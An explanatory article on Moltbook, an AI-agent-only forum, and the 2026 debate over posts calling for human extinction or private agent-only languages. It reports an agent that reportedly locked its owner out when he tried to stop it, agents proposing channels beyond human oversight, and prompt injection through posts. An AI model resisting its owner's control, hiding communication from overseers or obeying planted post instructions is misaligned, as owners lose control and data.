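# Media and public reaction to reports of AI agents disparaging humans

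## Moltbook and the posts that alarmed people

Moltbook is a Reddit-like internet forum that opened on 28 January 2026. Its rules allow only AI agents to post, comment and vote, though people may read. Within days, some posts insulted humans, called for their extinction or proposed ways for agents to talk without humans being able to follow. Screenshots spread on the social network X. Some news outlets then reported that bots were plotting against humanity, while others reported that much of the material was fake. Some observers have since interpreted the episode as an early sign of AI turning on people. Others have seen it as theatre, or as poor evidence for a danger they still consider real.

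An AI agent is a program built on a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that can take actions as well as answer questions. NPR's *Moltbook is the newest social media platform* gives the examples of organising an inbox and booking travel. Agents on Moltbook use this ability to write posts.

### How an agent comes to post

Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, free software by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger that anyone can install on a home computer. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, a user turned Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, into a lobster-themed personal assistant called Clawdbot. After trademark trouble with Anthropic, the name changed to Moltbot and, soon after, to OpenClaw. The many lobster jokes on the forum come from the original theme.

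Matt Schlicht, a technology entrepreneur, was an early user of OpenClaw. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, he installed it on a new Mac mini and named his agent Clawd Clawderberg in tribute to the head of Meta. He described to the agent a Reddit-like site where only agents could post directly, and he soon had a working prototype with its help.

To put an agent on Moltbook, a person first installs OpenClaw and connects it to a language model. The owner can then write a personality for the agent in a plain text file called SOUL.md, which sets its tone, interests and limits. Moltbook provides a second file, SKILL.md, which contains instructions for agents and suggests topics, including "share something you helped your human with today". The owner claims the agent by posting a message on X. After that, a timer called the heartbeat controls the agent's visits. *The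 Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the agent becomes active every four hours or more, reads new content, posts or comments if the model's output calls for it, and goes dormant again. It posts by sending commands to another program, so nobody has to type anything into a web page.

Three invented cases show how differently a post could come about:

- **An agent acting on its schedule.** A bookkeeper sets up an agent to sort invoices and goes to bed. At three in the morning the heartbeat fires, and the agent posts a grumble about invoices that arrive as blurry photographs. Nobody asked for it.
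- **An agent told by a person what to say.** A student instructs an agent to post something frightening about robots taking over, and the model produces 300 words of threats.
- **A person posing as an agent.** A marketer writes the threat by hand and sends it to the site with an agent's access key. No language model has touched it.

WBUR (2026) describes people doing what the student and the marketer do, and others registering hundreds or thousands of accounts so their bots could talk up a topic among themselves. In every case, readers of the forum see a post under an agent's name.

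Even the bookkeeper's agent is less independent than it looks. If the bookkeeper wrote "sarcastic" in the personality file, the agent's sarcasm comes partly from the bookkeeper, even when it posts overnight. In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) calls this "delegated agency". A person writes the instructions once, and the software keeps following them among other agents, with results the person may never have foreseen. An owner could write hatred of humans into the file on Monday, and the agent could publish hostile posts all week without further instructions.

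Moltbook grew very fast. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans welcome to observe*, counted 39 posts on 28 January, 351 the next day, 6,565 on the 30th and 37,420 on the 31st. By 2 February the site claimed over 1.5 million agents, a figure that Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* attributed to the site. Far fewer posted or commented. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, found 27,269 agents that had done so in a public archive of the site's first nine days.

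### The posts that became news

The most notorious post, "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE", came from an account named "evil". It opened with "Humans are a failure" and added that they "are made of rot and greed". The Express Tribune's *Moltbook* reproduced the titles of the manifesto's four articles: The Human Plague, Shatter The Cage, The Final Deletion and The World of Steel. The text said humans "do not need to exist" and called their age "a nightmare that we will end now". It named no target and gave no date, and the reported passages don't contain a plan.

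At least one agent, which We Got This Covered's *AI agents just launched their own social media platform* identified as profwhiskers, replied scornfully that the manifesto was "giving edgy teenage energy" and added, "HUMANS LITERALLY CREATED US??" It is less clear how the other agents responded. Zhang and colleagues report that 17% of responses treated the manifesto as a legitimate philosophical position, but they give the same figure for replies to all the posts their software flagged as attacks, so it may not describe this thread in particular. Across all those flagged posts, 7.5% of replies were warnings or reports and 4.9% went along with the post.

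A high score on Moltbook at the time also did not show that many agents agreed with a post. A commenter on the LessWrong post *36,000 AI agents are now speedrunning civilization* found the manifesto in third place on the site with 44,000 points, and We Got This Covered later reported 111,380 upvotes. In the archive that Zhang and colleagues used, it has a score of 190 and 2,966 comments. They do not explain the gap, but they describe a post by another agent that published working code for casting 50 votes at once through a flaw in the voting system.

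Most of the posts about private channels that made the news contained no threat. One complained that "the humans are screenshotting us". Platformer reports that other agents responded by proposing an "agent-only language" for private talk. Futurism found agents discussing how to talk "without human oversight", and one that urged the rest to "join the revolution!" by building a website without human help. Some of the proposed languages were meant instead to save tokens, the units of text that a model processes and that its owner usually pays for. At least some of the screenshots in this group showed posts that did not exist on the site.

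Other posts complained about "my human", the usual term on Moltbook for an agent's owner, in the style of office humour. On 30 January an agent called bicep described summarising a 47-page PDF, cross-referencing it with three other documents and adding headers and action items. Its owner replied: "Can you make it shorter." bicep joked that it was now mass-deleting its memory files. The Express Tribune's *Moltbook Mirror* recounts that another agent announced a lawsuit over unpaid overtime because it had to debug code around the clock without a "molt day" off. PauseAI's *Is the birth of Moltbook a seminal moment* lists a thread called "ROAST THE HUMANS: Machine-Only Comedy Night". Much of the "my human" material was friendly, too. Jiang and colleagues quote a newly started agent that mentions the owner who named it and then wonders at being there at all.

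Reports often lumped together a call for extinction, a proposal to talk in private and a joke about a thankless boss, though a reader could reasonably worry about one and not the others. IBTimes UK's *Your AI Assistant Hates You* went from the manifesto to the 47-page PDF in a few lines, under a headline that made the joke sound like a threat. Futurism put the agent-only language and the manifesto in one paragraph about bots that appeared to be plotting against their creators. *Moltbook Mirror* went from the overtime lawsuit to the purge.

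### How common hostile posts were

People who knew Moltbook only through screenshots would have overestimated its hostility. 10a Labs had a language model classify 228,684 posts from 28 January to 13 February, and it labeled 12.88% of them manipulative. That is the highest figure that might seem to measure hostility, but the class includes love-bombing, appeals to fear, exclusionary talk and demands for obedience as well as anti-human rhetoric. Jiang and colleagues used the same definition, and their example is an invitation to join the Church of MEOWL, whose token holders "shall be spared" when Skynet rises. 10a Labs warns that the class may include too many posts, and its human reviewers disagreed with the model's labels most on this class.

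Narrower counts come out around half a percent. Zhang and colleagues searched 137,485 posts for keywords and found 646 anti-human ones, or 0.47%, against 13,644 pro-human ones, or 9.92%. They call the anti-human content "marginal and often satirical". Li ran a similar search over 226,938 posts and compared the days before an outage in early February with the days after it, for each kind of post that had made the news:

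| Share of posts, from Li's keyword search | Before the outage | After the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-human | 0.43% | 0.06% |
| Secret language | 0.75% | 0.48% |
| "My human", friendly or not | 17.2% | 4.4% |

Keyword searches are crude. Li's anti-human list includes "humans are" and "obsolete", so a post saying that humans are kind would count, and a post about obsolete software might too. The "my human" row is a poor measure of resentment, since every agent was shown the phrase in the site's own instruction file.

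The searches also missed a large batch of hostile posts. On 31 January two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman, posted 5,295 near-identical messages ending in "No more humans", 4,999 of them within a single minute. 10a Labs thinks one operator probably ran both accounts. None of Li's listed keywords matches the slogan, and the batch is eight times the size of Zhang and colleagues' entire anti-human count, so that count must leave out most of it. Adding the whole batch to the narrow counts would still leave hostile posts at just under 3% of the 10a Labs total.

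The same flood seems to account for much of the toxicity that Jiang and colleagues measured in the first days. They labelled 73% of 44,376 posts safe and 10.44% toxic, a class for insults, harassment and hate speech. But 3,987 of the 4,634 toxic posts appeared in the hour of the flood, and most of these were presumably copies of the slogan. Outside that hour, under 2% of posts were toxic. A script posting thousands of copies is a simpler explanation, at least for that hour, than Jiang and colleagues' suggestion that agents in a dense crowd slip into something like a frenzy.

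Hostile posts were also rare among the busiest threads. 10a Labs grouped 4,943 posts with more than 50 comments each by subject, and 20 were about human extinction and AI control. The largest group, with 294 posts, was about how agents keep their memory between sessions.

Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, classified almost 2.9 million Moltbook posts from a longer period, up to early May. They found that 79.80% were neutral and 8.04% were negative, a category that covers any gloomy or critical text, whatever its subject. Negative posts drew 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones, so they accounted for a larger share of the conversation than of the posts. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) measured lower toxicity on Moltbook than in human discussions on Reddit, though the threads it compared were not on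 matching topics.

### Dates

- **28 January 2026:** Moltbook opens.
- **30 January:** Daily posts pass 6,000. The first post that matches Li's anti-human keywords appears, and so does the complaint about the 47-page PDF.
- **31 January:** Screenshots of the purge manifesto circulate on X. The "No more humans" flood hits the site. The technology outlet 404 Media reports that an unsecured database lets anyone take control of any agent.
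- **1 to 3 February:** The site is offline for about 44 hours. Li gives both 31 January and 1 February as the start, but only the later date fits that length. When the site returns, every agent needs a new access key.
- **2 February:** The site claims over 1.5 million agents. The security firm Wiz publishes its account of the exposed database.
- **Later in February:** Moltbook adds a puzzle meant to keep humans from posting. A person can get past it by handing the puzzle to a language model.
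- **10 March:** Meta, whose chief executive had inspired the name of Schlicht's agent, buys Moltbook for an undisclosed sum.

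## The view that the posts showed AI starting to turn on humans

Two days after Moltbook opened, prominent people in technology were describing it as the start of something much larger than a forum. The most alarmed believed that AI agents had begun to organise among themselves, that some of their talk was hostile or secretive, and that people might not be able to control what came next. Those who took the alarm seriously disagreed widely about how much of this had already happened.

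### The first weekend on X

On Friday 30 January an X user shared posts in which agents proposed an "agent-only language", with the comment "We're COOKED". The billionaire investor Bill Ackman replied "This is frightening" and asked Elon Musk, the owner of X, for his thoughts. Musk answered "Concerning", according to The Daily Wire's *No Humans Allowed*.

Late that day Bill Lee, a board member of the cryptocurrency firm BitGo, posted "We're in the singularity", and Musk replied "Yeah". Axios' *No humans needed* explained the singularity as a theorised time when technology surpasses human intelligence and people can't necessarily control what happens next. The word also has a friendlier meaning. Ma (2026) notes in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* that the futurist Ray Kurzweil uses it for a merger of human and artificial intelligence, which he expects by 2045. Neither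 Lee nor Musk specified in the exchange which meaning he intended.

Musk commented again on Saturday, replying to a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. "Just the very early stages of the singularity," he wrote, adding that humanity was using much less than a billionth of the Sun's power. The remark about the Sun suggests that he was thinking about the long-run growth of civilisation at least as much as about rebellious bots, but Ma's headline presents the comment as a warning. Only one of Musk's three replies, "Concerning", expresses worry, and it was about agents talking in private.

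Bryan Johnson, a technology investor best known for his efforts to extend his life, shared a screenshot of the purge manifesto and called it "terrifying", as Landymore reports in Futurism's *Alarm Grows as Social Network Entirely for AI Starts Plotting Against Humans*. Of these famous people, only Johnson was responding to a post that called for the end of humanity; Ackman and Musk were responding to the idea that agents might hide what they wrote, and Lee to the site in general. "Terrifying" also leaves open whether Johnson thought the agents could carry out any of it. Flat claims that the bots had already turned on humans came only from less famous accounts, such as one that told its readers to "cook the clawdbots before they cook you".

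### Karpathy's two posts

Karpathy's opinion carried unusual weight because he had co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, later directed AI at Tesla, and had 1.9 million followers on X. On 30 January he called Moltbook "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing I have seen recently". In discussions of AI, a takeoff is a period when AI quickly goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, perhaps by improving itself. Karpathy was placing Moltbook near such an event, or near fiction about one, without saying that one had begun. He also wrote that people's agents were "self-organizing" and discussing, among other things, how to speak privately.

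In the screenshot he shared, an agent asked for end-to-end encrypted spaces where "nobody (not the server, not even the humans)" could read what agents wrote to each other unless the agents chose to share it. End-to-end encryption scrambles messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them.

An account called eudaemon_0 then replied to Karpathy on X as the agent behind the post. *Welcome to Moltbook*, Zvi Mowshowitz's long commentary on the forum's first days, reproduces the reply. The account said that its owner could read every message and that the encryption protected the pair's conversations from outsiders. This is hard to reconcile with "not even the humans", and Mowshowitz did not find it reassuring. Doubts also soon arose about whether the popular screenshots on this theme came from agents acting on their own.

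Karpathy answered people who accused him of overhyping the site on the same Friday, by Ma's account. He conceded that much of the activity was spam, scams and "slop", and that people had explicitly prompted or faked a good part of it to turn attention into advertising money. He also conceded that people had set language models talking to each other before. He called the site a "dumpster fire" and advised people not to run the software on their own computers. He had run his own agent in an isolated environment and wrote that "even then I was scared".

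In the rest of the post, he defended his interest by arguing that nobody had ever connected so many capable agents, 150,000 by his count, through a lasting shared "scratchpad" where each agent leaves text that others can pick up later. He thought people disagreed about Moltbook because some judge what agents do today ("the current point") and others judge how fast they are improving ("the current slope").

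"I don't really know that we are getting a coordinated 'skynet'," he wrote, referring to the AI in the *Terminator* films that tries to exterminate humanity. He did say that Moltbook "type checks" as the early stages of many takeoff stories, "the toddler version". Programmers say a value type checks when it is the right kind of thing for its place in a program, even if it is the wrong value. He was claiming only that Moltbook had the general shape of the opening of such a story.

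None of the dangers he described requires an agent that dislikes humans. He felt sure of "a complete mess of a computer security nightmare at scale", and thought other things might follow: text that spreads from agent to agent like a virus, better ways to get models past their safety training, large groups of agents acting in coordination, and delusions in both agents and people.

Landymore counted Karpathy among the "hype men" who "began to walk back their remarks", and quoted the word "overhyping" as an admission. In the full sentence, Karpathy wrote that he might be overhyping "what you see today" but was "pretty sure" he was not overhyping large networks of autonomous agents in principle. Ma presented the Skynet passage from the same post as a warning.

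Karpathy's first post gave the impression that agents were organising themselves in remarkable ways. He partly withdrew this in his second, granting that much of what people were admiring was prompted, fake or junk, but he still held that networks of this size are new and that their effects are very hard to predict. He had never claimed that there was a revolt. The timing also makes a change of heart less likely, because if Ma's dates are right, he published both posts on the same day, before Musk's remark about the early stages of the singularity.

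### Two columns about a preview

Alex Kantrowitz and Ross Douthat wrote several days later. Kantrowitz (2026), in *MoltBook Is A Warning*, an essay for his newsletter and The Boston Globe, called the site "a disturbing preview of what truly autonomous AI could be like". He granted that people had produced some of the conversations, and his subtitle describes the site as "mostly roleplaying this time". He wrote that AI insiders had noticed a resemblance to takeoff scenarios from science fiction, and that "it wasn't quite that, but perhaps a preview". He feared that people might be unable to restrain "a more serious iteration" of such AI.

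Kantrowitz's reasons are mostly about security and control rather than insults. Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of the security company CrowdStrike, told him that one flawed instruction or stolen identity could spread through a swarm of agents in seconds, faster than people could step in. Kantrowitz added that forums like Reddit tend to reward anger and shock, which he thought a bad thing to encourage in machines that had sometimes behaved in disturbing ways. He also saw the thousands of people who had connected their agents to the site despite the risks as a sign of how eagerly people might hand over control. This last point concerns the owners' behavior, so it would hold even if every hostile post were a prank.

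The Week's *Moltbook* (2026), a digest of press opinion, gave readers a stronger version of Kantrowitz's essay, summarising him as saying that "we should heed Musk's warning". The essay as it ran in his newsletter does not mention Musk and stops well short of saying that the singularity has begun.

Douthat, a columnist at The New York Times, went further on X than he did in print. He wrote that Moltbook suggested a group of AIs with moderate abilities "could self-radicalize toward an attempted Skynet collaboration", whereas stories of AI doom had tended to feature a single godlike intelligence. None of the other writers described a path from hostile talk to an attack on humanity so directly, though Douthat claimed only that it could happen. In another post he said he had no definite view of where things were going, and added that taking AI seriously requires "the occasional Yudkowskian moment",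 a reference to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

In *AI is to future as new world was to 16th century Europe*, Douthat (2026) invites doubters to spend some time on Moltbook, where agents "strategize about concealment from humans", and writes, "No, it's not Skynet. But it's the latest sign that we're going somewhere strange". The column gives Moltbook only a few lines and mostly compares the present with the early 1500s, when Europeans had heard of the Americas but could not tell what the discovery meant. Some might have expected a modest chain of islands, others whole continents, and others the Fountain of Youth. Douthat matches these respectively to the beliefs that AI will be another internet, that it will be another Industrial Revolution, and that people will merge with their machines or be killed by them.

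The middle view turned out to be right about the Americas, but Douthat does not assume it will be right about AI. He says he is a non-coder who depends on other people's conflicting reports, and he asks his readers only to give AI more attention. In *The Machine God's Existence Would Insist Upon Itself, Wouldn't It?*, deBoer considered even that too much, because he thought the media had focused on little else for more than three years.

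Of the six people whose comments spread most widely in this debate, only Lee and Musk said that something had already begun, and they called it the singularity. Johnson expressed fear without saying what he thought was happening. Karpathy, Kantrowitz and Douthat treated Moltbook as an early look at something that might come later.

### From hostile talk to future danger

None of them set out the case for future danger as a formal argument, but their remarks supply the steps:

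1. Agents can act. They can send email, run programs and buy things.
2. Agents now talk to each other at scale.
3. Some of that talk is hostile to humans.
4. Talk can shape action, because what an agent reads affects what it does next.

If all four hold, hostile talk among agents could one day lead to harm that nobody ordered and that people might not stop in time.

The economist Alex Tabarrok argued that for many questions it doesn't matter whether AIs really have wants and goals, as long as they act "as if" they do. He was answering the objection that a threat from a language model means nothing because the model only imitates what people have written. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, put the point more sharply in the New York Post's *Moltbook is new social media platform exclusively for AI* (2026). "This will not end well," he said, adding that "coordinated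 havoc is possible without consciousness, malice, or a unified plan" if agents have tools that reach real systems.

*In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) criticized the panic, and Kahn saw no robot uprising in the posts. But he wrote that once bots can act on people's computers, the difference between imitating a plot and plotting "may become somewhat moot".

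The fourth premise rests on the fact that a language model produces its output from the text it is given, called its context. When an agent reads a post, the post joins the owner's instructions in that context and can influence the agent's next reply or command. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent from the earlier example reads a post telling all free agents to forward their owners' invoices to a certain address. If the model treats this as an instruction, the agent emails the invoices, even if it has no grudge against the bookkeeper.

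People were already trying this on Moltbook. Kahn cites an analysis that found such hidden instructions in 2.6% of posts. Mowshowitz cites a test by Lucas Valbuena in which 91% of such attacks on OpenClaw succeeded. These figures make the fourth premise believable, though neither measures harm that resulted from a Moltbook post.

The claim that agents radicalise each other needs more support. Kahn notes that the models on Moltbook had finished their training, so reading a manifesto did not change them. A lasting change would have to be stored in something the agent keeps, such as its saved notes. After the site's first weekend, Astral Codex Ten found one agent, eudaemon_0, that seemed to have picked up a lasting idea from another. It reported that eudaemon_0 took the Islamic concept of *ikhlas*, or sincerity, from an agent with the personality of a Muslim jurist and made it central to its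 own outlook. Astral Codex Ten knew of no other agent that had done anything similar.

The second premise is also weaker than the site's size suggests, because the agents posted a great deal but conversed much less. Ramos, in *Emergent Behavior*, quotes a summary by David Holtz of Columbia University, who found that 93.5% of comments on Moltbook got no reply.

One story from that weekend did seem to show an agent turning on its owner. Kat Woods, who wants a pause in AI development, described an agent named sam_altman whose owner had told it to save the environment. The agent flooded Moltbook with pleas to save water by writing less. When the owner tried to stop it, it reportedly locked him out of his accounts and posted "Planetary survival > Admin privileges". A friend unplugged the small computer it ran on.

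Woods saw this as exactly what AI safety researchers had warned about, but she also asked the owner whether it was a hoax and had received no answer when she wrote. Mowshowitz guessed that it began as a joke to attract attention and then got out of hand. Even if every detail is true, the agent was pursuing a goal its owner had given it, not joining a rebellion it had read about on the forum. The story therefore supports the first premise but gives little support to the third or fourth.

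### What survives if posts were fake

The first premise does not depend on the posts, since OpenClaw agents can run programs and send email no matter who wrote the purge manifesto. The fourth premise also holds, and fake posts may even strengthen it. An agent that reads a manifesto cannot reliably tell whether a prankster or another agent wrote it, so a forged post could steer it as well as a genuine one. The second premise is weaker the more people were posing as agents, but Moltbook still connected a great many real agents.

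The hostile posts on Moltbook would be a preview of how agents will behave only if agents write such posts when left to themselves. A post that a person wrote or ordered can't support that claim, though it is still hostile text on Moltbook. Mowshowitz accepted that someone could have engineered any given post, and thought the most viral ones were the most likely to be fake. He defended the general picture by arguing that models had done very similar things in other settings. That may be true, but then the evidence comes from those other settings, and the Moltbook screenshots add little to it.

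The belief that a revolt was already under way has the least support. It requires that agents wrote the threats without being told to and were working together to carry them out. A forged post is not evidence that agents wrote threats unprompted, and even a genuine one would not show that they were working together.

Exposing fake posts barely weakens Yampolskiy's version of the argument, because it never relied on the insults to humans. It depends on large numbers of connected agents that have tools and can be influenced by what they read, and he says outright that malice is unnecessary.

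## The view that the posts were theatre and hype

On 6 February, nine days after Moltbook opened, Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review called it "AI theater". The phrase covers two claims. The first is that people wrote the alarming posts or told their agents what to write. The second is that when agents did write threats themselves, they were imitating threats in the Reddit threads and science fiction that language models learn from, so the posts are not evidence that the agents intended to carry them out.

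Critics often combined two claims, that people had written or prompted the posts and that the models were drawing on stories in their training data. Either could be true without the other. If a marketer typed the purge manifesto by hand, it is not evidence about language models. If an agent wrote it and nobody had suggested the subject, the first claim is false for that post, but the training-data explanation still applies. Mark O'Connell, in The Irish Times (2026), made both claims. He described the posts as "thin fictional frivolities" from models that had absorbed stories about sentient machines, and added that owners had very likely prompted them to attract attention.

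### People pulling the strings

Heaven granted that bots wrote some of the posts but called even these "more puppetry than autonomy". Bruce Schneier (2026) reposted this central passage in *On Moltbook*. Heaven relied on Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, a firm that builds agent systems for businesses, who said that "nothing happens without explicit human direction", from setup to publishing.

Greyling is right about setup but wrong about publishing, at least for agents on the usual schedule. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the heartbeat instruction, which tells the agent to fetch a file from Moltbook's website and follow it. No person has to approve what the agent then posts. In the earlier example, nobody chose the complaint about blurry invoices, although the bookkeeper did choose a sarcastic personality.

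The more specific an owner's prompt was, the more of the agent's behaviour it explains. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, searched X for owners discussing their prompts and found three, plus an agent that was talking about its prompt instead of following it. Most of the prompts were some version of "be crazy" or "go viral". Alexander thought that "go viral" was fairly neutral and that what agents did with it would be moderately interesting, whereas a prompt like "Start a religion" would make the result mere "order execution". Four cases is a small sample, and owners who gave detailed orders had a reason not to discuss them. But even the vague prompts support the theatre view, because an agent that has to be provocative on a forum for AIs can easily do so by threatening humans.

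Two writers tried the site with their own agents. The blogger behind brennan.day told an agent to write on Moltbook as freely as it liked, and it produced nothing surprising. The agent needed nudging to research, draft and publish, and the blogger deleted it after a few hours. Alexander's agent produced comments much like those already on the site. He also argued, in Astral Codex Ten's first post about Moltbook, that comments were arriving too fast for people to have written them all. That rules out the claim that people typed everything, but people could still have typed the few posts that became famous, or told agents to write them.

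Several famous posts looked suspicious. Brown (2026) reports in *No, AI Isn't Plotting Humanity's Downfall on Moltbook* that two of the viral posts about secrecy led back to people marketing messaging apps for AIs. Business Today (2026) quotes Heaven's report that the post Karpathy shared "was written by a human pretending to be a bot", though an account claiming to be the agent had answered Karpathy on X.

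Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, endorsed this view only in part. He called Heaven's article "good" but reserved "mostly right" for a different piece, about what Juergen Nittner II calls the "LOL WUT Theory". According to that theory, AI content becomes so easy for anyone to make, and so hard to tell from the real thing, that people eventually conclude they can trust nothing online. By this reasoning, it is not reassuring if the posts were fake, because the danger is that people cannot spot fakes.

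### Science fiction and Reddit in the training data

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, including Reddit threads and stories in which machines become conscious, resent their makers and revolt. On Moltbook, an agent's context contains the site's instructions, its owner's personality file and other agents' posts, and its model produces a likely continuation of that text. Because the site looks like Reddit and its speakers are AIs, a Reddit-style post about being an AI is a likely continuation. When the next agent reads that post, it becomes more likely to write another on the same theme.

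Kahn argues that the models behind the hostile posts have no objective of their own and produce whatever text is statistically likely. He also spoke to Dhruv Batra, a former Facebook researcher who had been through a similar scare over chatbots in 2017. Batra thought people were reading intent into the output.

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, was not surprised by the posts either. He told Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, that an agent sent to post on Moltbook will write something like "a Reddit comment with AI tropes". But in a post on X that Dataconomy quotes, he wrote that the site was creating "a shared fictional context for a bunch of AIs" and that he expected "some very weird outcomes" from their coordinated storylines.

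The journalist Max Read, whom Brown quotes, called Moltbook a "collectively authored auto-written science fiction story". He described the site's premise, a Reddit where AIs talk among themselves, as the story's prompt. Read was more worried about the human audience, and expected some of them to have their brains "fried by it".

Leif Weatherby of New York University argued in The New York Times that there was no threat of a "Marxist uprising of robots". According to The Week, he wrote that everything on Moltbook "is just words", recycled from things people had written and forgotten. He also made the authorship claim, and added that over 90% of posts got no response even though the site told bots to engage. David Holtz's similar figure counts comments rather than posts. By either measure, the bots rarely answered each other, which they would have to do to plot together. The Verge's *Humans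 are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* also reports Holtz's finding that over a third of messages were exact duplicates of viral templates.

In Marginal Revolution's *My Free Press column on Moltbook* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen gave a simpler reason to expect hostile posts. He described the agents as loops that keep responding to each other and will eventually say "virtually everything, including conspiracy talk". He also expected peacenik chatter and talk of favourite heavy-metal songs. On this view, so much talk was bound to produce the roughly half a percent of posts that were anti-human.

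These arguments are strongest as a point about evidence. A hostile post is evidence of hostile intent only if agents with that intent write such posts more often than agents without it. Suppose that an agent bent on harm would write a manifesto on one visit in a hundred, and that a harmless agent told to "be crazy" would do so equally often. A reader who finds a manifesto then learns nothing about which kind of agent wrote it. Sceptics therefore need to show only that harmless agents readily produce this material, not that agents lack intentions.

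Some posts do look like mere imitation. Brown quotes an owner whose agent posted about a conversation with "its human" that had never happened. Alexander almost believed an agent that thanked another for a better way of working, until he noticed its claim to have spent weeks debating software design. No agent could do that, and all the agents on Moltbook were only a few weeks old.

But imitating Reddit can't be the whole explanation. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared 73,899 Moltbook posts with 189,838 Reddit posts from five matched communities and found extremely unequal participation on Moltbook. The lower toxicity that *AI-human hybrid conversations* measured also counts against the simplest version of this explanation, since a model that merely replayed Reddit should be about as rude as Reddit. A likely reason for the difference is that the companies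 later trained their models to be polite and helpful. Holtz found that phrases like "my human" had no parallel in human social media, but Moltbook's own instruction file supplied that phrase.

Training data can explain a post's familiar style, but a post in that style can also contain true information that came from elsewhere. One of Willison's favourite posts began "TIL", Reddit's abbreviation for "today I learned", and described how an agent had gained remote control of its owner's Android phone, opened Google Maps and scrolled through TikTok. The post linked to a setup guide that Willison found "really useful".

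Willison is hard to place among the sceptics because he called Moltbook "the most interesting place on the internet" and most of its content "complete slop". He used the first phrase in the title of his 30 January post, which already mentioned "the expected science fiction slop", and the second in an interview with The New York Times a few days later. In *A Social Network for A.I. Bots Only. No Humans Allowed*, Willison recalls that the newspaper wanted to describe him as "intrigued" by the bots' science fiction talk, but he suggested "entertained" because he had seen it in earlier projects.

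The two opinions are compatible, because "slop" described only the writing. He was interested in how much more powerful agents had become in a few months, and how badly people wanted them. He had not dared to install OpenClaw himself. He pointed out that every agent was fetching and following instructions from one website, so a dishonest owner or an intruder could direct them all.

### The charge of hype

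In *Moltbook Is Pure “AI” Hype*, published in the newsletter of the podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, Muldowney, Hanna and Bender (2026) call the posts "at best interactive fiction". They note that nobody knows how many came from models answering each other rather than from people directing the models. They think readers see "emergent" behaviour, meaning behaviour that the system's parts cannot explain, because those readers already believe in it. They compare this to research in which AI abilities seemed emergent only because of the measure the researchers chose.

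Those who dismissed the posts as theatre and hype allow only two explanations for the excitement: either people were taken in by the fiction, or they were cynically promoting the technology. Neither explains Willison, who recognised the fiction at once but was excited by what the agents could do, even though he thought the software was dangerous.

ArtReview's *AI Is Nothing Without Its Theatre* applies the theatre metaphor to the whole AI industry, arguing that the industry uses science fiction to make its products seem more advanced than they are. The article also questions whether planning secret channels in public shows any intelligence. That is a good objection to the idea of a competent conspiracy, but it doesn't show that an incompetent agent is safe.

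ArtReview's case against particular people is weaker. It claims that Moltbook's failures had not yet appeared on Karpathy's X feed, but he had called the site a "dumpster fire" there and conceded that people had faked a good part of the activity. It also says that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, hired OpenClaw's creator because Moltbook had impressed him so much. Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Altman dismisses Moltbook as likely fad* (2026) reported almost the opposite on 3 February. Altman said that Moltbook might be a passing fad, "but OpenClaw is not". He thought that software that could write code and make general use of a computer was "here to stay", and he promoted OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, at the same event. By March, Fortune (2026) had described Moltbook's first week as its most viral, which fits his suggestion that the site might be a fad.

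Although Meta bought the site, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said nobody should be surprised that the bots "talk like us", because they had been trained on human writing. Telecomlive's *Meta’s CTO* quotes his remarks, which he made in an Instagram question-and-answer session.

These dismissals count against the idea that the alarm was simply industry marketing. But they are also self-interested, because a company that sells agents benefits if customers believe that the agents' talk is meaningless and their ability to act is valuable.

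### From borrowed words to real actions

The training-data explanation accounts for where a text came from, but it doesn't show that an agent couldn't act on it. An agent's model produces commands the same way it produces posts, by predicting text. If it has learned from programmers' writing how to delete a folder, and the software around it runs the command, the folder is deleted. That deletion also began as predicted text, so calling a threat "just words" isn't enough to dismiss it. Muldowney and colleagues themselves define agents as systems in which a model's output can launch other programs.

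Kantrowitz gave this reply in his newsletter, Big Technology, where he wrote that the ability to act separates Moltbook from "a bunch of crazed AIs shouting at one another online". Alexander developed it with a story about a man who plays a barbarian warlord at a Renaissance fair. The man keeps doing what a real barbarian would do until he has raised a horde, robbed the bank and overthrown the mayor, and by then it hardly matters whether he is still playing. Alexander also applied the idea to ordinary chatbots. Even if ChatGPT is only playing the role of a helpful assistant, as some theorists hold, a person who asks it for a pasta recipe still gets one.

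In a passage that The Week quotes, Dave Lee of Bloomberg called Moltbook "performance art" and wrote that "the world's best Elvis impersonator will never be Elvis". That is true, but an impersonator still really sings the songs. Lee's comparison is about what an agent is, while the worry is about what it might do.

Casey Newton of Platformer argued more modestly that the posts were worth attention because the way bots talk can show how well their makers have aligned them, or got them to behave as intended, even if the bots have no feelings or desires. This can be true even when a bot is repeating its training data. If a company trains its model not to call for human extinction and the model does so anyway, the training has failed, though that does not mean the model would harm anyone.

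One of the sceptics' two main replies is that the danger depends on which tools owners give their agents, and owners can take those tools back. Brown accepted that AIs might prompt each other to use their tools, but then quoted an X user, Arnav Gupta, who pointed out that agents "only have tools we give them". This is a fair answer to fears of a rebellion, but it is less helpful on accidents, because owners had already given their agents a great deal of access. Willison described people buying separate computers for their agents as a precaution and then connecting them to their private email.

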